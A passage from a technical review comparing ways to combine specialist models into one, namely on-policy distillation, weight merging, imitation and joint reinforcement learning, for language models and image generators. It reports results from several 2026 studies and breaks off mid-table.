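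In *PMOPD*, Liu and Zheng (2026) compared how whole blocks of training on different tasks changed the weights. They trained on code, reasoning and mathematics in turn, four times over, and found the 16 main directions in which each task changed each weight matrix. The overlap between two tasks' directions was 0.13 to 0.15, where 1 means identical. Random directions would overlap far less, by about 0.004 in a matrix that reads Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584-dimensional hidden state, though Liu and Zheng describe the measured overlap as low. Removing the overlapping part from later updates raised the average score over the three tasks from 63.9 to 67.0 with the same schedule, so the tasks did interfere somewhat along the shared directions.

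### Why it should still interfere less

Distillation changes when conflicts between tasks do damage. A 1,000-token reply gives the student 1,000 targets instead of one score, and these targets don't depend on whether the reply succeeds. Even when every rollout for a prompt fails, the teacher's predictions differ from the student's on most tokens. Ma and colleagues report that the student plateaued in instruction following after about 25,000 samples from that domain, and in software engineering after about 30,000.

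The student also does not need to explore. Schaul and colleagues found that the plateaus caused by ray interference vanished when they trained directly on the correct actions, and a teacher's predictions serve much the same purpose. Gradients from different tasks may still conflict, but learning the weakest task no longer depends on the model happening to succeed at it.

The specialists are also close together, because reinforcement learning usually moves them only a little from their common starting point. In Ma and colleagues' runs, the loss against the mathematics specialist began at about 0.04 nats per token. The student therefore has only a short way to move, which limits the second-order harm described earlier. A stronger teacher with a different starting point can be farther away, and distilling from it can fail badly.

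A task the student has mastered also continues to influence training, because the loss rises as soon as the student's predictions drift from the teacher's, even if its answers are still correct.

Distillation measures every task's loss in nats, so no task has a reward with an unusually wide scale, but the strength of the signal still differs between tasks. At the start of Gao and colleagues' run, the average signal per token was 0.019 for mathematics, 0.063 for code and 0.091 for instruction following, nearly a fivefold range. These differences depend on how far each specialist has moved from the student, and they change as the student catches up with each one at a different speed.

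### Imitating the teachers' outputs

A way to combine specialists that takes less compute is to have each one generate outputs for its own prompts and train the student on all of them by supervised learning. For an image generator, the developer mixes the teacher's pictures with noise and trains the student to predict the velocity, as in ordinary flow matching. Each teacher needs to run only once, and the developer can store its outputs, discard the poor ones and reuse the rest. The method doesn't need the teacher's probabilities, so the teacher's vocabulary or design can differ from the student's.

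Imitation raises the probability of text sampled from the teacher, which minimises the forward KL
$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \sum_v \pi_T(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}$$
at each position. In the three-token example this is 0.085, close to the 0.092 for the reverse KL, but the two penalise different mistakes. The forward KL becomes very large when the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher writes, so it pushes the student to cover everything the teacher does, including behaviour unrelated to the reward.

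The main weakness of imitation is that the student trains only on text the teachers wrote. When it writes for itself, one unusual choice can put it in a position that no training example covered, and its next choices may be worse. If a student has a 1% chance of such a choice at each of 100 steps, about 63% of its outputs will contain at least one. On-policy distillation avoids this by training the student on its own outputs, including its mistakes. Imitation can still be a useful starting point, and Fang and colleagues use it for one version of their student before distillation.

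### Merging the specialists' weights

The merged model has parameters
$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_0)$$
where $\theta_0$ are the starting model's parameters and $\theta_i$ are specialist $i$'s. Setting every $\alpha_i$ to 1 adds the specialists' updates, and setting each to $1/N$ averages them. Adding the updates shifts each specialist's parameters by the sum of all the other specialists' updates. The resulting drop in performance on its task therefore follows the same second-order formula as forgetting, and it stays small if the other updates are short and avoid the directions to which that task is sensitive.

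Merging requires specialists with the same architecture and, in practice, the same starting point. It also can't correct the combined model's mistakes, because nobody tests that model until the merge is finished.

The merging experiments by Zhu and colleagues described earlier are part of a method they call Parallel-RL. Besides adding and averaging the updates, they tried two rules that keep only part of each update. One uses a singular value decomposition to keep the strongest component of each weight matrix's change. The other, TIES, drops the smallest changes, picks the sign with the larger total magnitude for each parameter, and averages only the changes with that sign. The table gives the recovery for each rule, and for the sum followed by brief joint training, as the ratio of average gains across six benchmarks.

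| How the updates combine | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 66% | 38% |
| Sum | 71% | 51% |
| Strongest component of each matrix | 72% | 66% |
| TIES | 86% | 78% |
| Sum, then brief joint training | 115% | 123% |

Averaging four updates applies each at a quarter of its strength, yet the smaller model kept two thirds of the gains. Either most of a specialist's improvement comes from the first part of its update, or the other specialists' updates supply some of it. TIES did better than the plain sum, which suggests that many small changes in the updates were noise or conflicted with each other.

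The brief joint training is ordinary reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks, but it starts from a merged model that already succeeds often enough on every task to learn from the rewards.

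## How distillation can lose abilities too

A distilled student can end up worse at a task than it was before distillation, even though it gets a target at every token or denoising step. The target may be bad, because the teacher is wrong or because its predictions are too far from anything the student would generate. A task that has most of the weight in the loss can interfere with another. The student can also forget an ability that no training prompt uses. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

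### A stronger teacher that made the student worse

A developer could use an existing, stronger model as the teacher instead of training a mathematics specialist. Ma and colleagues tested this by replacing the specialist they had trained from the student's own starting point with Qwen3-235B-A22B, changing nothing else. This model is much larger and better at mathematics than their student, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They ran both forms of the loss described earlier, one using only the token the student wrote and the other using the teacher's 64 most likely tokens. The table shows scores in per cent.

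| Mathematics teacher | Loss | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | IFBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 45.4 | 54.5 | 42.7 | 35.8 |
| Own specialist | Written token | 51.5 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 50.4 |
| Own specialist | 64 tokens | 51.8 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | Written token | 45.6 | 51.6 | 79.3 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64 tokens | 0.9 | 0.4 | 73.0 | 51.2 |

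With the written-token loss, the student learned nothing useful from the stronger teacher and lost 2.9 points on AIME 2026. With the 64-token loss, training collapsed at about step 18, and the final model solved fewer than 1% of the problems.

Ma and colleagues attribute both failures to the distance between teacher and student. The reverse KL at the start was about 0.19 nats per token with Qwen3-235B and about 0.04 with the specialist. The average advantage of a token that the student writes equals minus this KL, so training with the more distant teacher mostly penalised whatever the student wrote. With Qwen3-235B, the student's entropy fell from 0.30 to 0.21 as it narrowed towards a single way of answering, while with the specialist it stayed near 0.30.

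That run may have failed more completely because the 64-token loss covers only tokens on the teacher's list. If the student puts nearly all its probability on other tokens, the loss is at most 1 nat and its gradient almost vanishes, so training barely corrects the student. The full reverse KL would be about 14 nats if the student put nearly all its probability on a token to which the teacher gives a probability of one in a million. A student that starts close to its teacher is unlikely to drift that far.

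Mathematics performance collapsed while instruction following and software engineering did not, so there was little interference between the tasks. The problem was a bad mathematics target. Training teachers from the student's own starting model corrects it.

The experiment changed the teacher's size, training history and style all at once, and a large difference between teacher and student does not always do this much damage. In *MOPD-Router*, three specialists with 4 billion parameters taught a student with 1.7 billion, and the student's average over nine benchmarks rose from 27.1 to 37.5. This student shared fewer likely tokens with the teachers than a 4-billion-parameter student did. One of the paper's rules for weighting teachers therefore includes a factor that reduces a teacher's influence wherever teacher and student put little probability on the same tokens. Removing that factor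 lowered the smaller student's average from 36.7 to 34.1 and raised the larger student's by about half a point.

### Teachers that are wrong about the prompt

A teacher from the right starting point can still be wrong about a particular prompt. *Learn from Whoever Is Right* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained specialists in chemistry, materials science and physics and had each answer every training question. The specialist for the question's subject was right on 52.9% of questions, while at least one of the three was right on 65.7%. On the physics questions, the chemistry specialist was more accurate than the physics specialist.

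Their method lets a specialist teach a question only if it answered that question correctly. The student writes eight replies, and the qualified specialists critique each wrong one without revealing the answer. A slowly updated copy of the student then reads the critiques, along with one of the student's correct replies if there is one. The student learns to match the copy's predictions without seeing the critiques or the correct reply. The table shows average accuracy over the three subjects, in per cent, for five students that had already trained on all three.

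| Student | Before distillation | Specialist chosen by subject | Specialists that answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.4 | 48.5 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.9 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | 64.2 | 67.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 56.4 | 59.9 | 62.0 |

Choosing teachers by checking the answers always did at least as well as choosing them by subject, but three of the five students still ended below their starting scores. Qwen3-4B fell from 71.4% to 62.3% in materials science, its best subject, while its score in its weakest subject rose by about 2 points. Better teachers did not prevent this forgetting during distillation. The test has only 79 questions per subject, so differences of a few points are uncertain.

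For Qwen3-8B, checking the specialists' answers mattered most when several specialists taught the same question. When all three gave critiques whether or not they had answered correctly, the average score fell to 60.6%, below the starting score. Checking added less than a point when only the subject's own specialist taught. The method also needs questions with an answer key, which rules out most writing tasks and much image generation.

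*MOPD-Router* chooses teachers afresh at every token, without an answer key or a subject label. Its best rule, ExpertAlign, compares two differences over the student's 16 most likely tokens:
$$e_i(v) = \log\frac{\pi_i(v)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v)}, \qquad d_i(v) = \log\frac{\pi_i(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}$$
Here $\pi_i$ is teacher $i$, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model all the teachers started from, and $\pi_\theta$ is the student. The first difference is what the teacher learned in its specialised training, and the second is the change it would make to the student. A teacher counts only if the two point in a similar direction, and its weight is proportional to the cosine between them. If no teacher qualifies, the student skips that token.

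Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the mathematics teacher, after training, gives it 0.6. If the student gives it 0.3, following the teacher would raise that probability, which on this token passes on what the teacher learned. If the student already gives it 0.8, following the teacher would lower it towards 0.6 and undo part of the same change.

The table shows averages over nine benchmarks for the 4-billion-parameter student, trained on prompts that came with domain labels.

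| Choice of teacher | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.0 |
| Equal average of all three teachers | 48.2 |
| More weight to the more confident teacher | 50.5 |
| One teacher, chosen by the prompt's label | 50.6 |
| ExpertAlign, labelled teacher only | 51.8 |
| ExpertAlign, fixed weights for a whole reply | 52.6 |
| ExpertAlign | 54.6 |

Confidence was a poor guide because the mathematics teacher was more confident than the others on almost any text. ExpertAlign gave more than half of the weight to teachers from other domains, even on prompts with a clear label. This student starts as the base model, so the two differences are identical at first and the rule begins as an equal average. The rule's advantage must therefore come later in training, once the student differs from the base model. The method needed 18% more computation per token.

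Gao and colleagues had less success with mixing teachers. When they replaced the single teacher's target with the average of all three wherever the three roughly agreed, the student's score fell by 0.83 points. Both studies suggest that a plain average weakens the guidance from the teacher specialised in the task. Any gain from using several teachers depends on how they are weighted, and the weighting changes the target but not how much each task contributes to the loss.

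### One domain takes most of the updates

In Gao and colleagues' ordinary distillation run, instruction following supplied only 1% of the tokens in the loss. It was the first domain to stop improving and the only one whose score fell in the middle of training, by 11% between steps 100 and 200. The distilled student averaged 28.05, below both a joint reinforcement learning run (28.96) and a model made by adding the specialists' updates together (30.46).

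The first change gives each domain a third of the weighted tokens, which multiplies the weight of an instruction-following token by about 33. Reaching the same balance by adding prompts would take about 34 times as many instruction-following prompts and leave little room for mathematics and code.

Equal token shares did not keep the domains equal for long, because the signal per token shrinks as the student approaches its teacher. Within 25 steps, instruction following fell from 49% of the total signal to about 9%, while code rose from 40% to 64%. Giving more weight to smaller signals can help in reinforcement learning, but it fails here because a small signal means that the student has nearly finished learning from that teacher. When Gao and colleagues tried it, instruction following gained weight as it converged, which made it converge faster and raised its weight again. Its signal shrank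 more than thirtyfold, its weight more than tripled, and training broke down at step 74. The second change therefore gives more weight to domains with larger signals, by multiplying each domain's weight by the size of its signal relative to the average.

The third change is to recompute the advantages before each update, using the student's current probabilities. Training code often splits one batch of replies into several updates, and the first update changes those probabilities. Advantages that still use the old ones may correct a gap that has already closed. Recomputing adds no measurable time, because the code calculates the current probabilities anyway.

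| Version | Updates per batch | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 1 | 21.26 | 19.26 | 43.64 | 28.05 |
| Equal token shares | 1 | 20.55 | 19.57 | 47.53 | 29.22 |
| Equal shares, then weight by signal | 1 | 21.00 | 19.31 | 49.50 | 29.94 |
| Ordinary distillation | 4 | 21.62 | 19.72 | 46.49 | 29.28 |
| Equal shares, then weight by signal | 4 | 23.05 | 21.07 | 47.16 | 30.43 |
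| All three changes | 4 | 22.42 | 21.73 | 49.58 | 31.24 |

Gao and colleagues report that recovery rose from 35.6% to 83.4%. They also adopted a larger batch with four updates, which accounts for part of that rise. Ordinary distillation with the same batch recovers about 54%, so the three changes account for the remaining rise to 83.4%.

The evidence for weighting by signal is weaker than the totals suggest. With one update per batch, the rule moved weight towards code and away from instruction following, which ended with about 17% of the weighted tokens. Yet the instruction score rose by 2 points while the code score fell slightly. Each instruction prompt was tested only once, so a 2-point difference is roughly one standard error. In *MOPD-Router*'s retest, Gao and colleagues' method beat ordinary distillation by 0.7 to 1.7 points in three settings and lost to it by 2.3 points in the fourth.

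*D³-MOPD* (2026) changes how many prompts each domain supplies, without changing the loss. A separate program tracks each domain's reverse KL during training, estimates how much the student still has to learn and how fast it is improving, and adjusts the mixture. With four teachers and a Qwen3.6-35B-A3B student, this closed 97% of the average gap between the student and its teachers, compared with 63% for a fixed mixture. It reached the same peak performance in about a third as many rollout steps, and the student beat the specialist teachers on three of seven benchmarks.

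*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) adapts this scheduler to five domains and gives its formula. For domain $d$, let $g_d$ be the current KL divided by its initial value, and let $v_d$ be the recent rate at which the KL has been falling, or zero if it has been rising. Dividing each product $g_d v_d$ by the largest one gives $u_d$, and the domain's share of the prompts is
$$p_d = 0.1 + 0.5\,\mathrm{softmax}_d(u/0.5)$$
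If one domain has $u = 1$, another has 0.5 and the other three have 0, the first gets 38% of the prompts, the second 20% and the others 14% each.

A domain can have $u = 0$ because the student has learned everything its teacher offers, has stalled far from the teacher, or is forgetting what it learned, in which case the KL rises. The formula gives all three cases the same minimum share. Gao and colleagues' rule depends only on the remaining gap, so it would give extra weight to the stalled domain and the one being forgotten. The stalled domain might then use up updates without improving, which D³-MOPD's rule avoids.

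These methods also address different problems. Equal token shares reduce interference from tasks with long replies. Shifting prompts away from finished domains saves computation, and would do so even if the tasks did not affect one another. Both methods use the KL to measure progress. *Nash-MOPD* (2026), another scheduler, cautions that a student with zero KL has met its training target but may still do poorly on a benchmark.

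### Prompts that miss what the teacher knows

A teacher corrects only what the student writes, so if no training prompt asks for a reply in exactly three paragraphs, the teacher never corrects the student's mistakes on such requests. Developers who trained the teachers themselves can reuse the teachers' training prompts, as the GLM-5 developers did, but those who start from someone else's open model usually can't because its training prompts are not public.

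Chen and colleagues faced this limit when they tried to restore the general abilities of the role-play and medical models described earlier. The specialised model was the student and also the teacher for its own domain, while the original open model was the teacher on 10,000 public prompts. The table shows the average over nine general benchmarks.

| Model | Role-play | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.4 | 53.4 |
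| Specialised model | 30.9 | 41.0 |
| Ordinary distillation | 43.8 | 42.3 |
| Three general prompts for each domain prompt, mixed | 46.1 | 43.2 |
| Same ratio, in separate updates | 46.5 | 44.6 |
| Full method | 49.1 | 45.8 |

Ordinary distillation restored 57% of what the role-play model had lost, but only 10% of what the medical model had. The full method restored 81% and 39%, respectively. On a creative-writing test, the original model scored 65.8 and the role-play model 4.2. Ordinary distillation raised the role-play model's score to only 13.7, and the full method raised it to 33.3. The domain scores stayed close to or above those of the specialised models.

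Chen and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to conflict between the general and domain gradients, whose inner product was mostly negative during training. As in *UP-MOPD*, the student starts exactly at one of its teachers, which makes such conflict likely. They therefore take three updates on general prompts, then one on domain prompts. Separating the updates added 0.4 points in role-play and 1.4 in medicine. They also drop the replies on which teacher and student already agree and double the general teacher's signal on the rest. In role-play, these steps added 2.6 points, far more than the separation did.

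All of this helps the student learn more from the prompts it has, but it can't correct a skill that those prompts never use. The experiments also do not isolate the effect of prompt coverage, because the original prompts were unavailable for comparison. The medical model may have recovered less because its training had moved it further or because it needed more steps. A direct test would be to add prompts with explicit formatting rules and check whether the IFEval score recovers while the other benchmark scores stay the same.

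### An anchor for abilities that no specialist teaches

The specialists themselves may lack an ability worth keeping. In *Flow-OPD*, Fang and colleagues worried that text and layout specialists would teach the student to make duller pictures, so they added the second teacher mentioned earlier, which guides the student on every prompt. This teacher, which they call an anchor, is a frozen model they had trained on a mixture of two scores, DeQA for image quality and PickScore for human preference. They compared students trained with and without the anchor. The aesthetic score, HPS-v2.1 and ImageReward (another model of human preference) are automatic ratings that were not used in training.

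| Model | Aesthetic score | HPS-v2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.87 | 0.298 | 1.02 |
| Joint training | 5.93 | 0.310 | 1.23 |
| Distillation without the anchor | 5.89 | 0.300 | 1.26 |
| Distillation with the anchor | 6.23 | 0.330 | 1.36 |

Without the anchor, the student was no worse than the starting model on any of the three measures, so these scores give no evidence that the anchor prevented forgetting. Distillation from the task specialists improved picture quality only a little, and adding the anchor improved it by more. The anchor therefore worked here mainly as an additional teacher for a skill that the specialists lacked.

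The anchor scored only 0.64 on GenEval and 0.66 on OCR accuracy, far below the layout and text specialists. The comparison above covers only quality and preference, so it does not show how much text rendering or layout ability the student lost by following a blend of the two teachers. Applying the anchor only to a separate set of general prompts, much as Chen and colleagues did with the original language model, would avoid that loss, but it would protect only the abilities those prompts draw on.

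## Comparisons on image generators

*DiffusionOPD* (Li et al.) and *Flow-OPD* (Fang et al.), both from May 2026, compared distillation with joint training on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and concluded that distillation works better. However, the better joint run in *DiffusionOPD* reached 0.95 on GenEval, while the one in *Flow-OPD* reached 0.73. Results for joint training on image models therefore depend heavily on how researchers set it up, and later studies report joint runs that come close to the distilled students.

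### Three specialists and four combined models

Li and colleagues used three reward tasks: GenEval, OCR and aesthetics. Their aesthetics reward mixes PickScore with HPSv2.1, for human preference, and ClipScore, for prompt match.

Li and colleagues trained the GenEval specialist with the method from *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which adds noise to finished pictures, then trains the model towards those that scored well and away from those that scored badly. In its original tests, the method raised the GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. For the OCR and aesthetics specialists, Li and colleagues used GRPO-Guard, a variant of Flow-GRPO with a different clipping rule.

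The two joint training runs, one with each algorithm, alternated between the three tasks' prompts. The sequential baseline used DiffusionNFT in stages. The table gives wall-clock hours and scores, and its last column is the paper's own average over eight metrics.

| Model | Hours | GenEval | OCR | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no guidance | | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 | 0.204 | 5.13 | 0.000 |
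| Starting model, with guidance | | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.279 | 5.36 | 0.484 |
| GenEval specialist | 46.9 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 22.04 | 0.248 | 5.24 | 0.473 |
| OCR specialist | 33.2 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 22.27 | 0.272 | 5.26 | 0.550 |
| Aesthetics specialist | 85.8 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 24.02 | 0.346 | 6.22 | 0.698 |
| Joint, GRPO-Guard | 129.9 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 23.12 | 0.307 | 5.61 | 0.763 |
| Joint, DiffusionNFT | 128.4 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 22.59 | 0.282 | 5.41 | 0.715 |
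| Sequential, DiffusionNFT | about 148.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 0.331 | 6.01 | 0.851 |
| Distilled student | 97.0 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 23.99 | 0.342 | 6.15 | 0.929 |

Joint training did well on GenEval and OCR, the two rewards that a program can check. The joint DiffusionNFT run scored within a point of the GenEval specialist and three points above the OCR specialist. Both joint runs fell short on aesthetics, achieving 74% (GRPO-Guard) and 59% (DiffusionNFT) of the specialist's PickScore gain over the unguided starting model.

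The sequential model ended two points below the specialists on both GenEval and OCR. It came much closer to the aesthetics specialist than either joint run did, so its average was higher. The distilled student matched the specialists almost exactly on all three tasks. It also equalled or beat the aesthetics specialist on ClipScore and on two preference scores not used in training, ImageReward and UnifiedReward.

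Li and colleagues also tried three other ways of passing the specialists' skills to one student. One was supervised training on pictures that the teachers generated. The other two, DMD and TDM, come from work on speeding up image generators and train the student on its own pictures. With all three, the student learned more slowly and reached lower scores than when it matched the teacher's prediction at every denoising step.

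### Counting the hours

The 97 hours for distillation consist of 85.8 hours to train the slowest specialist and 11.3 hours of distillation. This assumes that the three specialists train at the same time on separate machines. The runs take about 177 hours one after another, compared with about 130 for joint training and 148 for sequential training. Distillation was therefore the fastest method given enough hardware, but it used the most total computation.

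Distillation looks more competitive when specialists already exist, because the last stage took only 11 hours. To add a fourth reward, a developer can also keep the old specialists, train one more and distil again.

The joint runs also trained for less than the specialists' combined 166 hours, which would slow them even without interference. A fairer comparison would let a joint run train for 177 hours and spend about half of that time on aesthetics.

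### What the average measures

Li and colleagues compute the average by rescaling each metric so that the lowest score in the table becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then taking the mean. Six of the eight metrics are scores from models that judge preference or prompt match, so the average mostly measures aesthetics. Applying this rule to the printed scores gives 0.98 for distillation, 0.93 for sequential training, and 0.82 and 0.73 for the joint runs. These values are higher than the published averages, but the order is the same. The aesthetics specialist scores 0.86, more than either joint run, although it fails about half of the GenEval test.

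The table below shows the average recovery on GenEval, OCR and PickScore. It weights the three tasks equally and uses each task's own specialist as the target.

| Model | Recovery from the unguided start | Recovery from the guided start | Total hours | Hours with parallel specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, GRPO-Guard | 0.89 | 0.76 | 130 | 130 |
| Joint, DiffusionNFT | 0.87 | 0.74 | 128 | 128 |
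| Sequential, DiffusionNFT | 0.96 | 0.92 | about 148 | about 148 |
| Distilled student | 1.00 | 1.00 | 177 | 97 |

The methods rank in the same order, but the size of the gap between them depends on the starting model. Without guidance, the starting model is so poor that every method appears to recover most of the gains.

### One algorithm for all tasks

Li and colleagues chose the better algorithm for each specialist but used one algorithm for all three tasks in each joint run. This difference may explain part of the joint runs' shortfall. In their tests, GRPO-Guard consistently reached higher aesthetics scores than DiffusionNFT, so the joint DiffusionNFT run would probably have scored below the aesthetics specialist even without interference.

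The choice of algorithm seems to matter less for GenEval. The joint GRPO-Guard run scored 0.89, seven points below the DiffusionNFT specialist. In *Self-OPD*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a GRPO-Guard model trained on GenEval alone, which scored 0.95 on a version of the test that gives partial credit. The guided starting model scores about the same on this version (0.62) as on the usual one (0.63). If the two versions are comparable, the algorithm explains only about one of the seven points.

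The over-optimisation of OCR under DiffusionNFT, described earlier, can be severe. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that OCR training with DiffusionNFT alone lowered PickScore from 22.34 to 20.53 and ImageReward from 0.87 to −0.81. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026) describes the same collapse in image quality under DiffusionNFT and another algorithm, AWM. Its proposed method matched or exceeded their OCR reward without the collapse.

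Li and colleagues' joint DiffusionNFT run nearly matched the collapsed model's OCR accuracy (0.96 compared with 0.97) but scored higher on image quality, with a PickScore of 22.59 and an ImageReward of 1.08. The rewards for the other tasks apparently preserved image quality that OCR training alone would have destroyed, so joint training is not always harmful.

### A sequential baseline that was partly joint

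The scores in the sequential row are those Zheng and colleagues published for their own multi-reward model. Wang and Pang (2026), in *DiffusionRVGE*, call the same model DiffusionNFT's "joint model" and describe its training as having five stages. The training was partly sequential and partly joint, because the general preference rewards stayed active while GenEval and OCR were switched on and off, as described earlier.

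This makes the model a poor test of forgetting and may explain why it did so well on aesthetics. Its training time is also uncertain. Li and colleagues mark their figure of 148 hours as approximate. Wang and Pang ran the official code and estimate that training took at least 2,000 GPU-hours.

### Rewards added one at a time

Fang and colleagues used the public Flow-GRPO models for GenEval, OCR and PickScore as specialists, and trained a fourth on a blend of PickScore and DeQA, which measures image quality. Their joint run used 32 GPUs for about 50 hours, or 1,600 GPU-hours. They also tried joint training and distillation from two better starting points, a model trained to imitate the specialists' pictures and a merge of the specialists' weights.

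| Model | GenEval | OCR | DeQA | PickScore | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.63 | 0.59 | 4.07 | 21.64 | 0.717 |
| GenEval specialist | 0.94 | 0.65 | 4.01 | 21.53 | 0.805 |
| OCR specialist | 0.64 | 0.92 | 4.06 | 21.69 | 0.802 |
| Quality specialist (DeQA and PickScore) | 0.64 | 0.66 | 4.23 | 23.02 | 0.758 |
| PickScore specialist | 0.51 | 0.69 | 4.22 | 23.19 | 0.734 |
| Joint | 0.73 | 0.83 | 4.33 | 21.84 | 0.817 |
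| Imitation, then joint | 0.85 | 0.86 | 4.29 | 21.79 | 0.852 |
| Merging, then joint | 0.84 | 0.86 | 4.18 | 21.87 | 0.844 |
| Imitation, then distillation | 0.91 | 0.92 | 4.29 | 21.83 | 0.882 |
| Merging, then distillation | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4.31 | 23.05 | 0.902 |

Fang and colleagues argue that training on a single reward severely damages other abilities, but their table shows only one large loss, where the PickScore specialist fell from 0.63 to 0.51 on GenEval. This loss is probably real, because the GRPO-Guard model that Zhang and colleagues trained on PickScore also fell, from 0.62 to 0.40, on their partial-credit version of GenEval. Fang and colleagues' other specialists lost almost nothing. On OCR, the GenEval specialist gained six points and the PickScore specialist gained ten.

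The GenEval score fell from 0.94 to 0.73 as Fang and colleagues added rewards, probably in separate runs. The OCR score reached 0.91 when they added the OCR reward, then fell to 0.86 when they added PickScore and 0.83 when they added DeQA.

The final joint run recovered 32% of the specialist's gain on GenEval, 73% on OCR and only 13% on PickScore. Its GenEval result was poor even though three of every five epochs went to that task. This cannot be a general limit of joint training on this model, since Li and colleagues' joint runs reached 0.89 and 0.95 on GenEval.

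Fang and colleagues' average has the opposite bias to Li and colleagues'. Dividing DeQA by 5 and PickScore by 26, then taking the mean of the four scores, reproduces it. A one-point rise in PickScore, about two thirds of the specialist's gain, adds only 0.01 to this average, while raising GenEval from 0.73 to 0.93 adds 0.05. The student that began from imitation scored 21.83 on PickScore, no better than the joint run, but this weakness barely lowers its average. Students learned text rendering and layout through distillation with either starting point, but their preference scores improved only with the merged starting point.

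The student's lead in picture quality also depended on the anchor, the extra quality teacher described earlier. Without it, the student scored lower than the joint run on three of five automatic quality ratings.

### A better start for joint training

Starting from imitation raised the joint run's GenEval score from 0.73 to 0.85, while distillation from the same start reached 0.91. The better start therefore closed 12 of the 18 points between ordinary joint training and distillation. Starting from a merged model closed 11 of 20 points. On OCR, either start closed about a third of the gap, and on PickScore neither made any real difference. Much of distillation's advantage on GenEval therefore came from its starting point. But both starts require trained specialists, so joint training from them takes about as much compute as distillation.

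Fang and colleagues also tested the models on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark of how well images follow detailed descriptions. None of the training rewards uses it. In the table, "improved start" is apparently the merged model before further training.

| Skill | Starting model | Joint | Improved start | Improved start, then joint | Improved start, then distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.797 | 0.817 | 0.803 | 0.830 |
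| Shape | 0.567 | 0.580 | 0.613 | 0.599 | 0.629 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.739 | 0.734 | 0.741 | 0.745 |
| Complex descriptions | 0.380 | 0.368 | 0.387 | 0.384 | 0.394 |
| Spatial relations in depth | 0.374 | 0.368 | 0.425 | 0.402 | 0.457 |
| Counting | 0.593 | 0.639 | 0.646 | 0.627 | 0.684 |
| Relations other than position | 0.315 | 0.313 | 0.315 | 0.314 | 0.316 |

Joint training caused forgetting in the strict sense, lowering six of the seven scores below those of the improved model it started from. Only texture rose. The largest drop was in spatial relations in depth, where joint training undid almost half of the gain over the original model. It also undid about a third of the gain on shape and counting, and most of the small gain on colour. These four scores still ended above the original model's.

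The drops are at most 0.023, and each comes from a single training run, so some may be noise. Distillation from the same starting point raised all seven scores. This is the clearest evidence on image models that distillation does less harm to skills outside the rewards, although the anchor may have contributed to the result.

### Joint runs that come close

Wang and Pang trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, OCR, PickScore, ClipScore and HPSv2.1 together. Their method generates a set of pictures and fits a regression that predicts differences in reward from differences between the pictures. The fitted coefficients give a direction that should raise the reward, and training shifts the model's velocity in that direction. The method does not need to differentiate the reward or backpropagate through the denoising steps.

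The sampling differed by reward. PickScore changes smoothly, so the comparisons used pictures that differ only slightly. GenEval is close to pass or fail, and small changes often leave the score unchanged, so the comparisons used pictures made from independent noise, and model updates used only the six lowest-scoring of each prompt's 24 pictures. A quality floor, set relative to the other pictures for the same prompt, also applied to GenEval and OCR prompts.

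Wang and Pang's joint model reached 0.94 on GenEval, 0.92 on OCR and 23.82 on PickScore after 404 GPU-hours, or about 50 hours on eight GPUs. They estimate that DiffusionNFT's model took five times as many GPU-hours, and theirs matched or beat it on seven of eight metrics. Their model also used about a quarter of the GPU-hours of Fang and colleagues' joint run, though on different GPUs, and scored 0.21 higher on GenEval. It scored 0.02 lower than Li and colleagues' distilled student on both GenEval and OCR, and 0.17 lower on PickScore.

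Wang and colleagues compared joint and single-reward training in PromptRL, their system that also trains a language model to rewrite prompts. They used a larger generator, FLUX.1-dev, and gave each prompt one reward.

| Training | GenEval | OCR | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per reward | 0.97 | 0.98 | 24.05 |
| One joint model | 0.93 | 0.96 | 23.94 |

FLUX.1-dev scores 0.66 on GenEval without reward training, so the joint model achieved about 87% of the specialist's gain on that benchmark. The losses are small, and some of them could come from splitting the data between three rewards.

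### Several skills in the same picture

Self-OPD has the strongest results of the joint methods on GenEval and OCR. At chosen denoising steps, it adds random noise to create eight versions of the next noisy image, finishes denoising each one without adding more noise, and scores the results. It also finishes and scores the image the model would have produced by default. Training moves the velocity towards versions that score higher than the default and away from those that score lower. Like distillation, this gives the model a signal at individual steps, but it doesn't need a teacher.

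Zhang and colleagues trained it on OCR and GenEval prompts, and scored each picture on its own task, PickScore and HPSv2, with weights of 3, 1 and 1. In testing, they measured preference separately on the pictures made for the OCR and GenEval prompts and on pictures made for a separate set of general prompts.

| Model | GenEval, partial credit | OCR | PickScore, task prompts | PickScore, general prompts | HPSv2, task prompts | HPSv2, general prompts |
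|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.62 | 0.58 | 22.66 | 22.41 | 0.282 | 0.300 |
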